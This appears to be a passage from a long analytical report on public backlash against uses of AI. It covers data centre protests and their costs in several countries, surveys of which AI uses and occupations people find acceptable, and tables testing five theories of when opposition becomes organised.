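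Data centres use 23% of Ireland's electricity and directly employ only 3,300 people, according to Friends of the Earth's *Join our protest for a data centre moratorium* (2026). The authorities restricted new grid connections around Dublin from late 2021 because they feared power shortages, then replaced those restrictions with looser rules in December 2025. There was hardly any public protest while the binding limit was in place, and the campaigners' march came after it had loosened.

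Finland's data centre protests began over the felling of trees. In September 2026 Google announced a €13 billion investment in Finland. According to The Break—Down's *Finland's Data Centre Protests* (2026), an interview with the organiser Sakari Bister, Google had felled as many as 400,000 trees around Muhos and Otanmäki without the required environmental assessments, and had to stop work there. Bister's group had launched a citizens' initiative to regulate data centres two days before the news broke. In October about 100 people protested outside Google's Helsinki office (Helsinki Times' *Protesters gathered outside Google's Helsinki office over data centre projects* (2026)).

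The November march in Helsinki drew about 1,300 people, according to the Finnish broadcaster Yle, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Backlash Spreads Across Europe With Data Center Protests* (2026). Organisers claimed 1,500 there and 3,000 nationwide, according to the communist newspaper Tiedonantaja's *Yli tuhat ihmistä marssidatakeskuksia vastaan* (2026). By either count, the turnout was far smaller than at the marches against Article 13. Laakkonen's *Yli tuhat ihmistä osoitti mieltä datakeskuksia vastaan Helsingissä* (2026) reported that the marchers asked for a freeze on projects until the rules improve, which is a more modest demand than a ban.

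Residents of Piaseczno, Poland, learned of a 70-megawatt data centre near them only when a fence went up around the site. They called a protest outside parliament for 6 November and asked the prime minister to intervene. Tomasz Ciechomski, of a residents' association that joined them, told Rzeczpospolita that local people bore the burdens while the profits were global, but that he didn't want to hold back Poland's technology.

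### Do data centres raise electricity bills?

A large new customer can raise or lower everyone else's bill, depending on what it costs to serve. Suppose a power company has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. A data centre then buys another 5 billion. If serving it adds $300 million a year in fixed costs, the charge falls to 8.7 cents, because the cost of the old network is spread over more sales. If it adds $800 million, the charge rises to 12 cents. If the company spends the $800 million and the data centre never opens, the charge rises to 18 cents.

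A separate rate for data centres, as in New Jersey, can break this link. In the second case, a rate of 16 cents for the data centre would cover the whole $800 million and leave other customers at 10 cents. The protection depends on how accurately the regulator estimates which costs the data centre caused, and on a contract that makes the developer pay even if it leaves early.

Researchers have linked growth in electricity demand to both lower and higher prices. A 2025 study led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have lower average prices after inflation. That growth could often use spare capacity. More recent demand has strained supply. PJM, the grid that serves 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, holds capacity auctions, which pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. Customers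 eventually cover the cost. PJM's independent monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost of one year's auction to data centres, including ones not yet built.

In 2024, legislative auditors in Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, found that data centres were paying their share of costs at that point. They also estimated that further growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's energy bill by 2040. *Thousands march in Dublin calling for a moratorium on data centres* (Conlon, 2026) reports that research commissioned by campaigners put the extra cost to Irish households at €715 million between 2015 and 2023, or about €40 a year for each household. That is a real cost, but it is too small to explain the size of recent energy bills.

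Forecasts of demand also vary widely. Bister cites estimates that data centres could triple Finland's energy consumption. A study for the industry's association estimates that they will use up to 19% of the country's electricity by 2030 (Helsinki Times' *Data centres set to consume nearly a fifth of Finland's electricity* (2026)). The forecasts probably differ largely because some count every announced plan and others count only those likely to go ahead.

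The industry has mainly responded by promising to cover its own costs. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to ask power companies to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, to stop seeking local property tax breaks, and to return more water than it uses. By making such promises, companies concede that the complaint about bills is reasonable. The promises are not enforceable unless a regulator or a contract makes them so, and they do not address noise or the loss of farmland.

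### Water

Data centres use little water by national standards. Berkeley Lab estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, roughly 0.1% of what the country's public water suppliers take from rivers, lakes and wells. Power stations used about 12 times as much water generating electricity for them. The Virginia auditors found that most data centres in the state used no more water than a large office building, though a few used much more.

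A national average does little to reassure residents of a small town in a dry region. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The city sued to stop a newspaper from publishing the figure, then gave up and released it in 2022. Residents who have to fight for a figure will probably distrust later ones. Secrecy is a common grievance in these disputes, including those in Festus and Piaseczno, and the visibility theory predicts that late disclosure will make people angrier.

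### Opposition to AI or to big buildings

John Egan, writing for the market research firm Industrial Info Resources, argues that communities oppose data centres for the same reasons they opposed fracking, wind farms and power lines. History mostly supports this explanation. Apple gave up a planned data centre in Athenry, Ireland, in 2018 after three years of planning objections and court cases. Amsterdam paused new data centres in 2019. Residents of Michałowice, near Warsaw, have been fighting one for four years, since around the time of ChatGPT's release, before most people had heard of generative AI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, links the towns' November votes to pollution campaigns that Black environmental organisers had run for years.

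Warehouses are a useful comparison because they are also huge, plain buildings that bring noise and serve customers elsewhere. Cities in southern California, including Colton, paused new warehouses around 2021, and in 2024 the state passed a law to keep new ones further from homes. Unlike data centres, however, warehouses didn't produce protests in 16 countries, and they employ far more people.

In Ontario, most people supported wind power and a local minority fought it. By contrast, 71% of Americans oppose data centres, and most of those opponents have never had one proposed nearby. Ordinary dislike of building work can't easily explain that. People may have read about bills elsewhere, or they may see little value in what the building is for. Bister, for example, complained that companies were building data centres "for almost no real value". Inside Climate News' *Report Highlights Community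 Pushback Stalling $64 Billion in Data Center Development Nationwide* quotes Data Center Watch on the change in attention: "What was once quiet infrastructure is now a national flashpoint".

Gallup's poll can't show whether people object to AI or to the building, because every respondent was told that the data centre would support AI. A better test would describe the same building to different people as an AI data centre, a data centre for online banking or a warehouse, and compare the answers. If the label made little difference, the opposition would be about the building. The timing gives a firmer clue than my reading of the evidence so far.

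The number of opposition groups more than doubled in the first three months of 2026, so attention spread far faster than anyone could have built data centres. The most likely explanation is that ordinary local grievances start most disputes, and hostility to AI and to large technology companies brings in people from elsewhere.

### Backlash levels and the five predictors

Identity threat is low in every row below, yet the limits are among the strictest that any use of AI has faced. Organised losers and visibility fit the record better, but the five predictors leave out that residents also had a public body that had to give permission first.

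| Case | Backlash level | Salience | Identity threat | Visibility | Organised losers | Moral objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres before the AI boom, to 2022 | 1 to 3, and 4 in a few places such as Athenry and Amsterdam | Low outside the areas affected | None | High near the site, low elsewhere | Moderate: neighbours with planning rights | Low |
| American AI data centres, 2023–2026 | 3, then 4 through local bans and New York's pause | Low at first, high by 2026 | Low | High, except where developers kept plans secret | High: neighbours, with environmental and consumer groups | Moderate, over who pays and who profits |
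| Ireland, 2021–2026 | 4 from 2021 to 2025, though grid officials set the limit without a backlash, then 3 | Moderate, rising in 2026 | None | High | Moderate to high | Moderate, over climate and bills |
| Finland, 2026 | 3, with work halted at two sites under existing law | High from September | None | High after news of the felling | Moderate, and growing | High, over the forests |
| Poland, 2022–2026 | 3 | Low to moderate | None | Low until building starts, then high | Moderate: residents' associations | Low to moderate |

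## Surveys that compare many uses of AI

Surveys that ask the same questions about dozens or hundreds of AI uses can show how an ordinary use compares with a notorious one, which detailed case histories of a few deployments can't. The surveys measure opinion, which the 0 to 4 scale leaves out, so they are mainly useful for testing whether people's moral judgements follow a pattern.

### Five qualities and a hundred uses

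Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI. The participants came from the online platform Prolific and matched the American population in sex, age and political affiliation. Forty of the items were personal uses, such as planning a party, 40 were uses by organisations, such as grading students' work, and 20 were ways people treat AI systems.

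Each participant saw 12 uses chosen at random, and each use got about 70 ratings. Participants first reported their experience of each use. They then ticked which of five qualities it had: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. Finally, they rated how acceptable it was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The researchers had chosen these five qualities from 12 candidates because they best predicted acceptability in a pilot survey of 120 people.

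Average acceptability ranged from 1.31, for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear bombs, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant. To test whether the qualities could predict these averages, the researchers fitted an equation to 99 of the uses, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for each use. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variance, and the researchers had set 50% in advance as the threshold for success. Risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6%, so the other three qualities matter too.

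For uses by organisations, the equation is:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

The value for each quality is the share of people who ticked it, from 0 to 1. The table shows the equation's results for three uses from the study.

| | Creating staff schedules | Hiring without human review | Replacing a worker because AI is more efficient |
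|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Creates benefit | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Dishonest | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Unnatural | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Reduces accountability | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| **Predicted acceptability** | 5.71 | 2.72 | 4.05 |
| **Actual acceptability** | 5.70 | 2.73 | 3.68 |

For hiring, the starting value of 5.92 falls by 1.05 for risk, 0.61 for dishonesty, 1.34 for unnaturalness and 0.67 for reduced accountability, and rises by 0.47 for benefit, which leaves 2.72. Unnaturalness explains nearly a third of the gap between hiring and scheduling, slightly more than risk does. A company that proved its hiring software was safe would therefore still face a lot of disapproval.

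The predictions for hiring and scheduling look very accurate partly because the researchers fitted the equation to these same uses. The wrong prediction for replacing a worker is more interesting. People disliked this use more than its five qualities imply, probably because none of those qualities covers harm to somebody's livelihood.

Another use in the study, handling customer service requests without human involvement, scored 5.12, 1.44 points more than replacing a worker and above the 4.86 that the equation predicts. Both uses eliminate jobs, but only the description of replacing a worker mentions a person who loses one. The visibility theory would predict this difference, but it isn't proof, because the two uses also differ in other ways.

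### Why 91.4% falls to 46.6%

The same people ticked which qualities a use had and rated its acceptability, a minute or two apart. Someone who already dislikes a use may call it risky and dishonest for that reason. If so, the equation's predictors partly measure the dislike they are meant to predict.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that, for each of two uses of AI, 80% of critics and 20% of supporters call it risky. If 90% of people are critics of the first use and 10% are critics of the second, then 74% of people call the first risky and 26% call the second risky. The whole difference comes from how many people dislike each use.

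To remove this effect, Eriksson and colleagues scored each use on each quality separately among people who found the use acceptable and those who found it unacceptable, then averaged the two scores. In the invented example, both uses would score 50% on risk. With these neutral measures, the five qualities accounted for 46.6% of the variance in acceptability.

The lower figure probably understates how well the qualities predict acceptability. Some people dislike a use because they think it is risky, as the theory claims, and the neutral measures remove much of that information along with the bias. They are also noisier, because when almost everyone rejects a use, only a handful of its 70 raters represent its supporters. The real predictive power of the qualities presumably lies between the two figures. Finding out where would require asking one group of people about the qualities and a different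 group about acceptability.

Critics and supporters agreed fairly well about which uses were riskier (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement) but hardly agreed about which were more beneficial (0.20). People who argue about a use of AI may therefore disagree more about whether it benefits anyone than about how dangerous it is.

Both percentages also concern averages across many people. Differences between uses account for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, and the rest comes from differences between people and from chance. The equation saves a forecaster little work, because using it requires asking the public whether a new use seems unnatural or dishonest, and the forecaster could ask how acceptable the use is at the same time. The equation is useful for showing what people object to.

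### Benefits and risks

A larger German study by Philipp Brauner and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 people to rate 71 statements about what AI might do in future, including driving, making art and fighting wars. Perceived risks and benefits together explained 96.4% of the variance in how much people valued these prospects, and benefits had more weight than risks (0.71 against 0.50 on a common scale). As in the American study, the same participants rated the risks, benefits and value, so the percentage is likely to be inflated in the same way.

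Benefits don't carry the greater weight for every kind of use. In the American study, benefit was the strongest quality for personal uses, with a weight of 2.72 against 1.04 for risk, and reduced accountability hardly mattered. For organisations' uses, the weight of benefit fell to 1.05, which was not distinguishable from zero, while dishonesty and unnaturalness counted for much more. People seem to be more forgiving of a tool that helps them personally than of what institutions do to others. This fits the welcome that free translation and Shazam received, since users chose both and benefited themselves.

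### Jobs that people would keep for humans

In their working paper *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked people about whole occupations and separated two kinds of resistance to AI. Performance-based resistance comes from doubts about how well AI does a job, so it should fade as AI improves. Principle-based resistance should persist even then, because it comes from the belief that AI shouldn't do the job at all.

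One survey asked 2,357 American adults, with quotas to match the census, about 940 occupations. Each participant saw the official titles and descriptions of 10 random occupations, according to Downes, Cranefield and Wu's *Morally Repugnant AI?* (2026), slides for a seminar that discussed the resulting paper. Participants said whether AI, given what it could currently do, should help workers with their core tasks, and whether it should take those tasks over completely. They then answered again while imagining AI that outperformed humans in the job at a much lower cost.

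In *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, a paper from Poznań University of Economics and Business, most respondents supported full automation by current AI in 30.0% of occupations. The share rose to 58.3% with better and cheaper AI. Between 94 and 96% of respondents accepted AI as a helper.

A separate seven-item scale measured moral repugnance. One item asked whether people would feel betrayed on discovering that the job involved AI. Friis and Riley called an occupation morally repugnant to automate only if the 95% confidence interval of its average score lay entirely above the midpoint of 4. About 12% of occupations met this test. Alvin Roth, the economist who wrote about repugnant markets, posted some of the scores on his blog in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026):

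| Occupation with a high score | Repugnance of using AI (1 to 7) | Occupation with a low score | Repugnance of using AI (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
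| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

People can object to robot athletes without fearing harm, since a robot sprinter would endanger nobody but would make the race pointless. The Poznań summary also puts artists and funeral directors in the protected group, and reports Riley's suggestion that a work of art can matter because a person made it. The experiments in which an AI label lowered people's opinion of a picture are consistent with that suggestion.

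None of the published summaries gives a score for translators, and the 100 uses in the study by Eriksson and colleagues don't include translation or image generation. The contrast between translators and illustrators therefore still rests on the case histories. A single score for translators might not help much, because the occupation includes people who translate appliance manuals and people who translate novels.

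The study has limits as a guide to which jobs the public will defend, because its 23,570 ratings are spread over 940 occupations, or about 25 each. If 13 people support automating an occupation and 12 don't, one person changing their mind would reverse the majority. These errors partly cancel out in the totals, but the classification of any particular occupation is uncertain. Small samples also widen the confidence intervals, so the study probably missed some occupations that people do find repugnant to automate. The true share of such occupations could easily be higher than 12%.

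More than 40% of occupations lacked majority support for automation even with the superior AI, but only 12% of all occupations counted as repugnant, so roughly 30% must lack support for some other reason. Respondents may have doubted that the AI would be superior, or they may have thought about the people who would lose their jobs to it, as the customer service comparison suggests.

Kirk Bansak and Elisabeth Paulson asked 9,000 people to choose between a human and an algorithm for approving loans or deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI* reports that 56% of those who believed algorithms were better at pretrial decisions chose the algorithm, while 63% of those who believed humans were better chose the human. Beliefs about performance evidently matter a great deal, but 44% of the people who thought the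 algorithm was better still preferred a human judge, which is hard to explain by performance.

Friis and Riley asked about "current" AI in a paper dated October 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. If most resistance is about performance, a new survey that also asked about current AI should find majority support in noticeably more than 30% of occupations.

The occupations where people resisted AI tended to pay more and to employ disproportionately many white and female workers. People were less opposed to AI doing the work of clerks and switchboard operators.

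### Jobs, tasks and tools

How a survey describes the work makes a large difference to whether people accept AI doing it. In the Harvard study, people rejected AI as a fraud examiner although it is capable of the work, a combination that Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* calls a "moral friction zone". Yet in the study by Eriksson and colleagues, using AI for much the same work, detecting fraud in financial transactions, got 5.60 out of 7, one of the highest scores. People may approve of the software and still dislike the idea of dismissing the examiner, or think that a person should make the accusation.

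Therapy is similar. Relying on an AI psychologist as one's main source of support got 3.14, below the midpoint, while relying on AI for emotional support during a crisis got 4.25.

Professionals also accept some uses of AI in their own jobs and reject others. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications staff which tasks they gave to generative AI and why. One lecturer would use it to find the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, because that "wouldn't be my contribution". A marketer would use it to extend an existing promotional picture but not to make an entire show poster, because she thought that took away the integrity of art. Some reasons were practical, such as inaccurate output, and others were about honesty and fairness.

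Stanford HAI's *What workers really want from artificial intelligence* reports a survey that asked workers how much they wanted AI for individual tasks and compared their answers with experts' ratings of what AI can do. Workers had little desire for AI in 41% of the tasks. These included writing creative content, as the identity theory predicts, but also preparing meeting agendas, which the theory doesn't predict.

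### Opposition that survives good news

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues that has appeared in several versions, tests whether opponents of AI are consequence insensitive, which psychologists treat as a mark of moral conviction. One of the researchers explained in Speak Now Regret Later, co-author Michael Inzlicht's newsletter, that consequence-insensitive people said they wouldn't change their minds "no matter how much good or how little bad" an application caused.

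Most participants didn't oppose AI, with opposition ranging from 6% to 44% depending on the use. But most of those who objected to a use said their view would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. In a revised version of the paper, most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits. Chatbots, the fourth use it covers, were apparently the exception.

The researchers also measured moral language in 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), AI ranked above vaccines and genetically modified organisms on this measure, and moral language rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late November 2022. Artists covered ArtStation with protest images that December, so ChatGPT may not explain the whole increase. Headlines also show how journalists frame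 a subject, which can differ from what readers think.

Much of the apparent conflict between these results and the Harvard study, in which most resistance faded once AI performed better, comes from what each study counts. Friis and Riley counted occupations in which more than half of all respondents supported automation. An occupation can meet that threshold even if nearly half the public would never accept automating it. Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues counted only opponents. If 44% of people oppose a use and 60% of those opponents (an invented share) would never change their minds, about 26% of the public would never accept it. The other 74% could easily give the use a majority, and both studies would be right.

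The quarter of respondents who say nothing would change their minds may matter more for backlash than the majority, as the anti-wind campaigns in Ontario showed. They would matter less if they don't mean what they say. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people who call a value absolute often relent when researchers ask them about small or unlikely violations of it. Respondents may also reject the question's premise. Someone who doesn't trust AI companies to tell the truth about safety can't easily imagine proof that a product is safe, so "nothing would change my mind" is a reasonable answer.

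Better questions would vary the consequences instead of asking people to predict their own reaction. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey about military AI, has three questions about principled opposition, such as whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The paper acknowledges that studying scepticism that depends on outcomes would need questions that vary performance, legality or civilian harm.

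### One attitude or many

The preprint's other main claim is that attitudes to different uses of AI reflect one underlying attitude. The researchers used structural equation modelling, which checks whether a few unmeasured variables can account for the correlations between people's answers. A model with one variable, a general tendency to moralise AI, fitted better than a model with a separate concern for each use. If that is right, there is little point in asking what is special about image generators, because the people who object to AI art are those who object to AI in general.

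In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, acceptability varied enormously from use to use and followed each use's qualities. This is compatible with a general attitude to AI also affecting people's ratings. Suppose Ann rates AI staff scheduling 7 and AI hiring 4, while Ben rates them 5 and 2. Both rate hiring three points lower than scheduling, but Ann rates each use two points higher than Ben does, so someone who knows her view of one can guess her view of the other. A general attitude can explain why Ann and Ben differ, while the qualities of each use explain why both rate hiring lower.

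*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found, in 2,601 judgements about everyday and working life, that participants trusted AI most for learning and travel (3.33 and 3.32 on average) and least for mental health (2.49). Each extra point of trust in AI went with about 0.47 of a point more desire for automation on a five-point scale, after allowing for other factors. Because trust varied between areas of life, it doesn't only reflect a general attitude to AI.

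Disagreement remains about how general the underlying attitude is. The preprint's uses (art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions) involve expression, judgement or intimacy. Adding fraud detection or grocery orders might well produce a second variable, because a person can consistently dislike AI in human relationships and not mind it in a warehouse. Sun and colleagues found that artists minded chatbots less than image generators, which suggests separate attitudes, but most of the professional artists in Jiang and colleagues' study avoid generative AI altogether, which suggests a general one.

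The researchers go further and conclude that moral attitudes to AI "emerge first", and that people find reasons later. The model can't show this because it describes correlations between answers that people gave at one time. Those correlations would look the same if people had first objected to one use, such as the theft of artists' work, and then extended that objection to the others.

Predicting backlash depends partly on whether general hostility to AI comes before or after grievances about specific uses. If the hostility comes first, almost any new deployment can become a target, and knowing the particular use doesn't help much in predicting backlash. If the grievances come first, a company can avoid trouble by avoiding certain uses, at least until enough grievances have turned people against AI altogether. A survey that followed the same people for several years could show which comes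 first.

### Whether experience makes people accept AI

In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, people with more experience of AI were more accepting of it. The correlation was 0.22, so experience accounts for about 5% of the differences in acceptance between people. The correlation was somewhat stronger for experience of a particular personal use (a median of 0.34). Across uses, it was much stronger (0.68 to 0.73), so the uses people knew best tended to be the ones they found most acceptable. Eriksson and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which acceptable uses spread, people get used to them, and acceptance rises further.

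This may be true, but a survey taken at one time can't show it. People who like AI try more of it, and companies launch the products they expect customers to accept. Either would produce the same correlations. The researchers' best evidence against the first explanation is that the link also held for organisations' uses of AI, which people often don't choose (a median of 0.21). But people may have chosen the employer or the bank, or chosen to pay attention to the AI. The researchers also found that the five qualities accounted for 43.9% of the effect of experience, because experienced people saw more benefit and less risk. That describes the link between experience and approval but doesn't show which came first.

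People don't always approve of familiar uses, either. Replacing workers and hiring without human review are among the dozen uses people reported the most experience with, but both score below the midpoint.

Studies that follow people over time are more useful. The Chinese painters in Meng and colleagues' study came to like AI more as they used it, and most of the Facebook users in Eslami and colleagues' study got over their anger at the feed, but neither study had a comparison group. A convincing test would randomly choose some people to get a tool, make others wait for it, and ask both groups about it before and after.

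### From a survey answer to a protest

Strong disapproval in surveys often doesn't lead to protest. In 2016 Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin reported that 64% of Americans opposed genetically modified food, and that 71% of these opponents said they would oppose it whatever the risks and benefits. Americans kept eating it, and more than 90% of the country's maize and soya is genetically modified. Opponents won a federal labelling law that year, but not a ban. The reasoning in the preprint on AI, which Inbar also worked on, implies that the technology should have been in serious political trouble. Europe's much stricter rules suggest that institutions and campaigners matter at least as much as moral conviction.

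Many of the uses that people find least acceptable hardly exist. People don't protest against robots that deliver babies (1.75) because no hospital has one. Clergy top the repugnance list, but few churches have tried to replace a priest. A low score for such a use suggests that people might object if somebody tried it, but it doesn't measure whether opponents would organize, or have a vote or a contract they could use to resist.

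People can also dislike AI's effect on their country without feeling personally threatened by it. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that American and British workers expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves. Olson's argument applies strongly to such people, who have little personal reason to give up their time to protest.

Those who do feel threatened may resist privately. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports a survey of 2,400 office workers and executives in the United States, Britain and elsewhere in Europe. In it, 29% of employees, and 44% of the youngest workers, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Some refused to use the tools or did poor work to make AI look bad. These acts would be level 1 at most, because they make no public demand. The survey also counted using unapproved AI tools as sabotage, though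 people who do this may like AI more than their employer does. Writer, one of the two firms behind the survey, sells AI software to companies, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

Uses of AI that people rate as acceptable can also meet a backlash. Eriksson and colleagues asked about relying on AI to choose all of one's news, entertainment and social media, and the average rating was 4.86, well on the acceptable side. The nearest real deployment is social media feeds, which now face some of the heaviest legal limits on any use of AI. The survey asked adults about their own media, but the limits mostly protect children, and the five qualities don't include harm to someone else's child. Participants also reported little experience of this use (1.86 on a scale from 1 to 5), although most Americans use feeds ranked by software. Many apparently didn't connect the question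 with the apps on their phones.

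## How well each theory fits the cases

Opinion is only a partial guide to protest, so a better test of the five theories is what opponents actually did.

The table below divides the six cases into 23 episodes, each covering one use of a technology over one period. Episodes at levels 3 and 4 count as loud, and those at levels 0 to 2 as quiet. Where opposition varied within an episode, the table gives the most typical level.

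Salience has two scores because protest itself makes news. One measures attention to the use before opposition began, and the other measures attention at its peak. Visibility measures how easily people can see the loss rather than the tool, since almost everyone can see Google Translate. Identity threat scores high only if people outside the trade also value the skill. The table leaves out synthetic performers, animation and the imitation of named artists, which overlap with other rows.

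| Episode | Level | Salience before / at peak | Identity threat | Visibility of the loss | Organised losers | Moral objection | Reason for disputed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday translation, 2006–2026 | 1 | Low / low | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Translators felt the threat strongly, but few outsiders prize the skill. |
| Literary translation, 2023–2026 | 3 | Low / medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Most complaints stayed at level 2, but one association joined a court case. |
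| AI dubbing, 2025–2026 | 4 | Low / medium | High | High | High | High | German actors have not yet won a limit. |
| Shazam, 2002–2026 | 0 | Low / low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Everyone can see the app, but nobody loses by it. |
| Content ID, 2007–2026 | 2 | Low / medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Uploaders see the loss and viewers don't. |
| EU upload filters, 2018–2019 | 3 | Low / high | Low | High | High | Medium | The loss was only a prediction, and organisation was strong mainly in Germany. |
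| Shop and film recommendations | 1 | Low / low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Displaced editors felt threatened, but there were few of them. |
| Facebook's News Feed, 2006 | 3 | Low / medium | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Users had no organisation until they formed a protest group. |
| Hidden ranking, to 2014 | 1 | Low / low | Low | Low | Low | Low | |
| Emotional contagion study, 2014 | 2 | Low / high | Low | High | Low | High | Visibility is for the period after publication. |
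| Ranked timelines, 2016 | 3 | Low / medium | Low | High | Medium | Low | A petition is a weak form of organised action. |
| Feeds for minors, 2021–2026 | 4 | Medium / high | Low | High | High | High | Parents organised late, and state lawyers did much of the work. |
| AI art as a curiosity, to mid-2022 | 1 | Low / low | Low | Low | Low | Low | |
| Training on artists' pictures, 2022–2026 | 3 | Low / high | High | High | Medium | High | Few illustrators have a union, but they share websites and can sue as a class. |
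| AI images in advertisements and games | 2 | Medium / medium | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Companies withdrew single items, which would score 4 on their own. |
| AI-generated music, 2023–2026 | 4 | Low / medium | High | Low | High | High | Record companies saw the loss and listeners didn't. |
| AI-written scripts, 2023–2026 | 4 | Medium / high | High | Low | High | Medium | Few viewers could see the threat before the strike. |
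| Replicas of screen actors, 2023–2026 | 4 | Medium / high | High | High | High | High | The writers' strike had already drawn attention to AI. |
| Replicas of game performers, 2024–2025 | 4 | Low / low | High | Low | High | High | The union was strong but could stop only part of the work. |
| Visual effects, 2023–2026 | 1 | Low / low | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Artists prize the skill more than viewers do. |
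| Data centres, to 2022 | 1 | Low / low | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Opponents won in a few places, such as Athenry. |
| American AI data centres, 2023–2026 | 4 | Low / high | Low | High | High | Medium | |
| European data centres, 2026 | 3 | Low / medium | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Salience and moral objection were higher in Finland and lower in Poland. |

### Each theory on its own

Thirteen of the 23 episodes were loud, so always predicting organised action would be right 13 times. The next table shows how often each theory's score would have correctly predicted whether an episode was loud or quiet. In one column, only a high score counts as predicting a loud episode. In the other, a medium score also counts.

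| Predictor | Right if only "high" means loud | Right if "medium" also means loud |
|---|---|---|
| Salience before opposition began | 10 | 12 |
| Salience at its peak | 15 | 19 |
| Identity threat | 17 | 14 |
| Visibility of the loss | 17 | 16 |
| Organised losers | 18 | 22 |
| Moral objection | 15 | 18 |

Identity threat does well in the creative trades, where every episode that scored high on it drew loud backlash. It fails everywhere else, because people organised against News Feed, ranked timelines, upload filters, feeds for minors and data centres, where no human skill was at stake. Online discussion of data centres fits this pattern. In *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts, 35% of the opposing posts fell under community resistance and secrecy, with words such as "power", "grid" and "planning", and 13% were political.

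Identity threat doesn't explain why translators stayed quiet either. They valued their skill as much as illustrators did, and they score only medium because outsiders valued that skill less. If the scores reflected how translators and visual effects artists themselves felt, the theory would correctly predict 15 episodes instead of 17.

Salience looks like a good predictor only when measured at its peak. Attention to the use was low before opposition began in ten of the 13 loud episodes and high in none. Much of the peak score therefore reflects coverage of the protests. Game performers won a binding limit with little public attention at any stage, which counts against Culpepper's account. His account may still describe what happens once a dispute has started, since attention helped the screenwriters hold out. AI companies may also add to this attention. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck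 AI'?* argues that the moral panic over AI, unlike earlier ones, owes much to the firms that build the technology.

The EU upload filters fit the visibility theory poorly. Uploaders could see Content ID blocking their videos and never marched against it, but tens of thousands of people marched against filters that the directive had not yet brought in. That case scores high on visibility only if a predicted loss counts as visible. Record companies, screenwriters and game performers also won limits while few outsiders could see what these groups stood to lose. Visibility better explains when people protest. Illustrators protested once they could search the training data for their own pictures, and residents of Piaseczno protested once a fence went up.

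The organised losers theory gets 22 episodes right, but this may overstate its fit, because many of its medium and high scores are based on organisation that formed during the dispute, such as the Facebook protest group and hundreds of local groups opposing data centres. Counting only losers who belonged to an organisation beforehand cuts the result to 15. Illustrators, parents and neighbours then become misses, and everyday translators become a false alarm because they already had professional institutes. The theory fits film very well, but can't by itself explain how illustrators without a union could sue and protest.

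Moral objection affected what opponents asked for more than whether they organised. Facebook's emotional contagion experiment drew strong moral objection but no organised action, while ranked timelines drew little moral objection but led to a petition. Moral objection to Content ID and visual effects was moderate, and little happened. The issue of consent gave illustrators and voice actors a legal claim.

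### The same technology, quiet and loud

Comparing a quiet and a loud use of roughly the same technology removes some of the differences between the cases. Each case supplies a pair:

- everyday and literary translation
- Content ID and the EU filters
- shop recommendations and feeds for minors
- AI art before and after mid-2022
- visual effects and screenwriting
- data centres before and after the AI boom

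In all six pairs, the loud case scored higher than the quiet one on organised losers. It scored higher on visibility in five pairs, on moral objection in four, on identity threat in three, and on salience before the opposition in only two.

The amount of work lost doesn't explain these differences. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, a study of a large freelancing platform, found that Google's neural translation reduced standardised translation jobs more than creative ones. Translators of standardised text, the quieter group, therefore seem to have lost more work to it.

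Visual effects and screenwriting offer one of the cleanest comparisons because the same studios were adopting generative AI in both during the same years. The clearest difference is the screenwriters' union. But visual effects work is also easier to move abroad, so the comparison can't isolate the union's effect.

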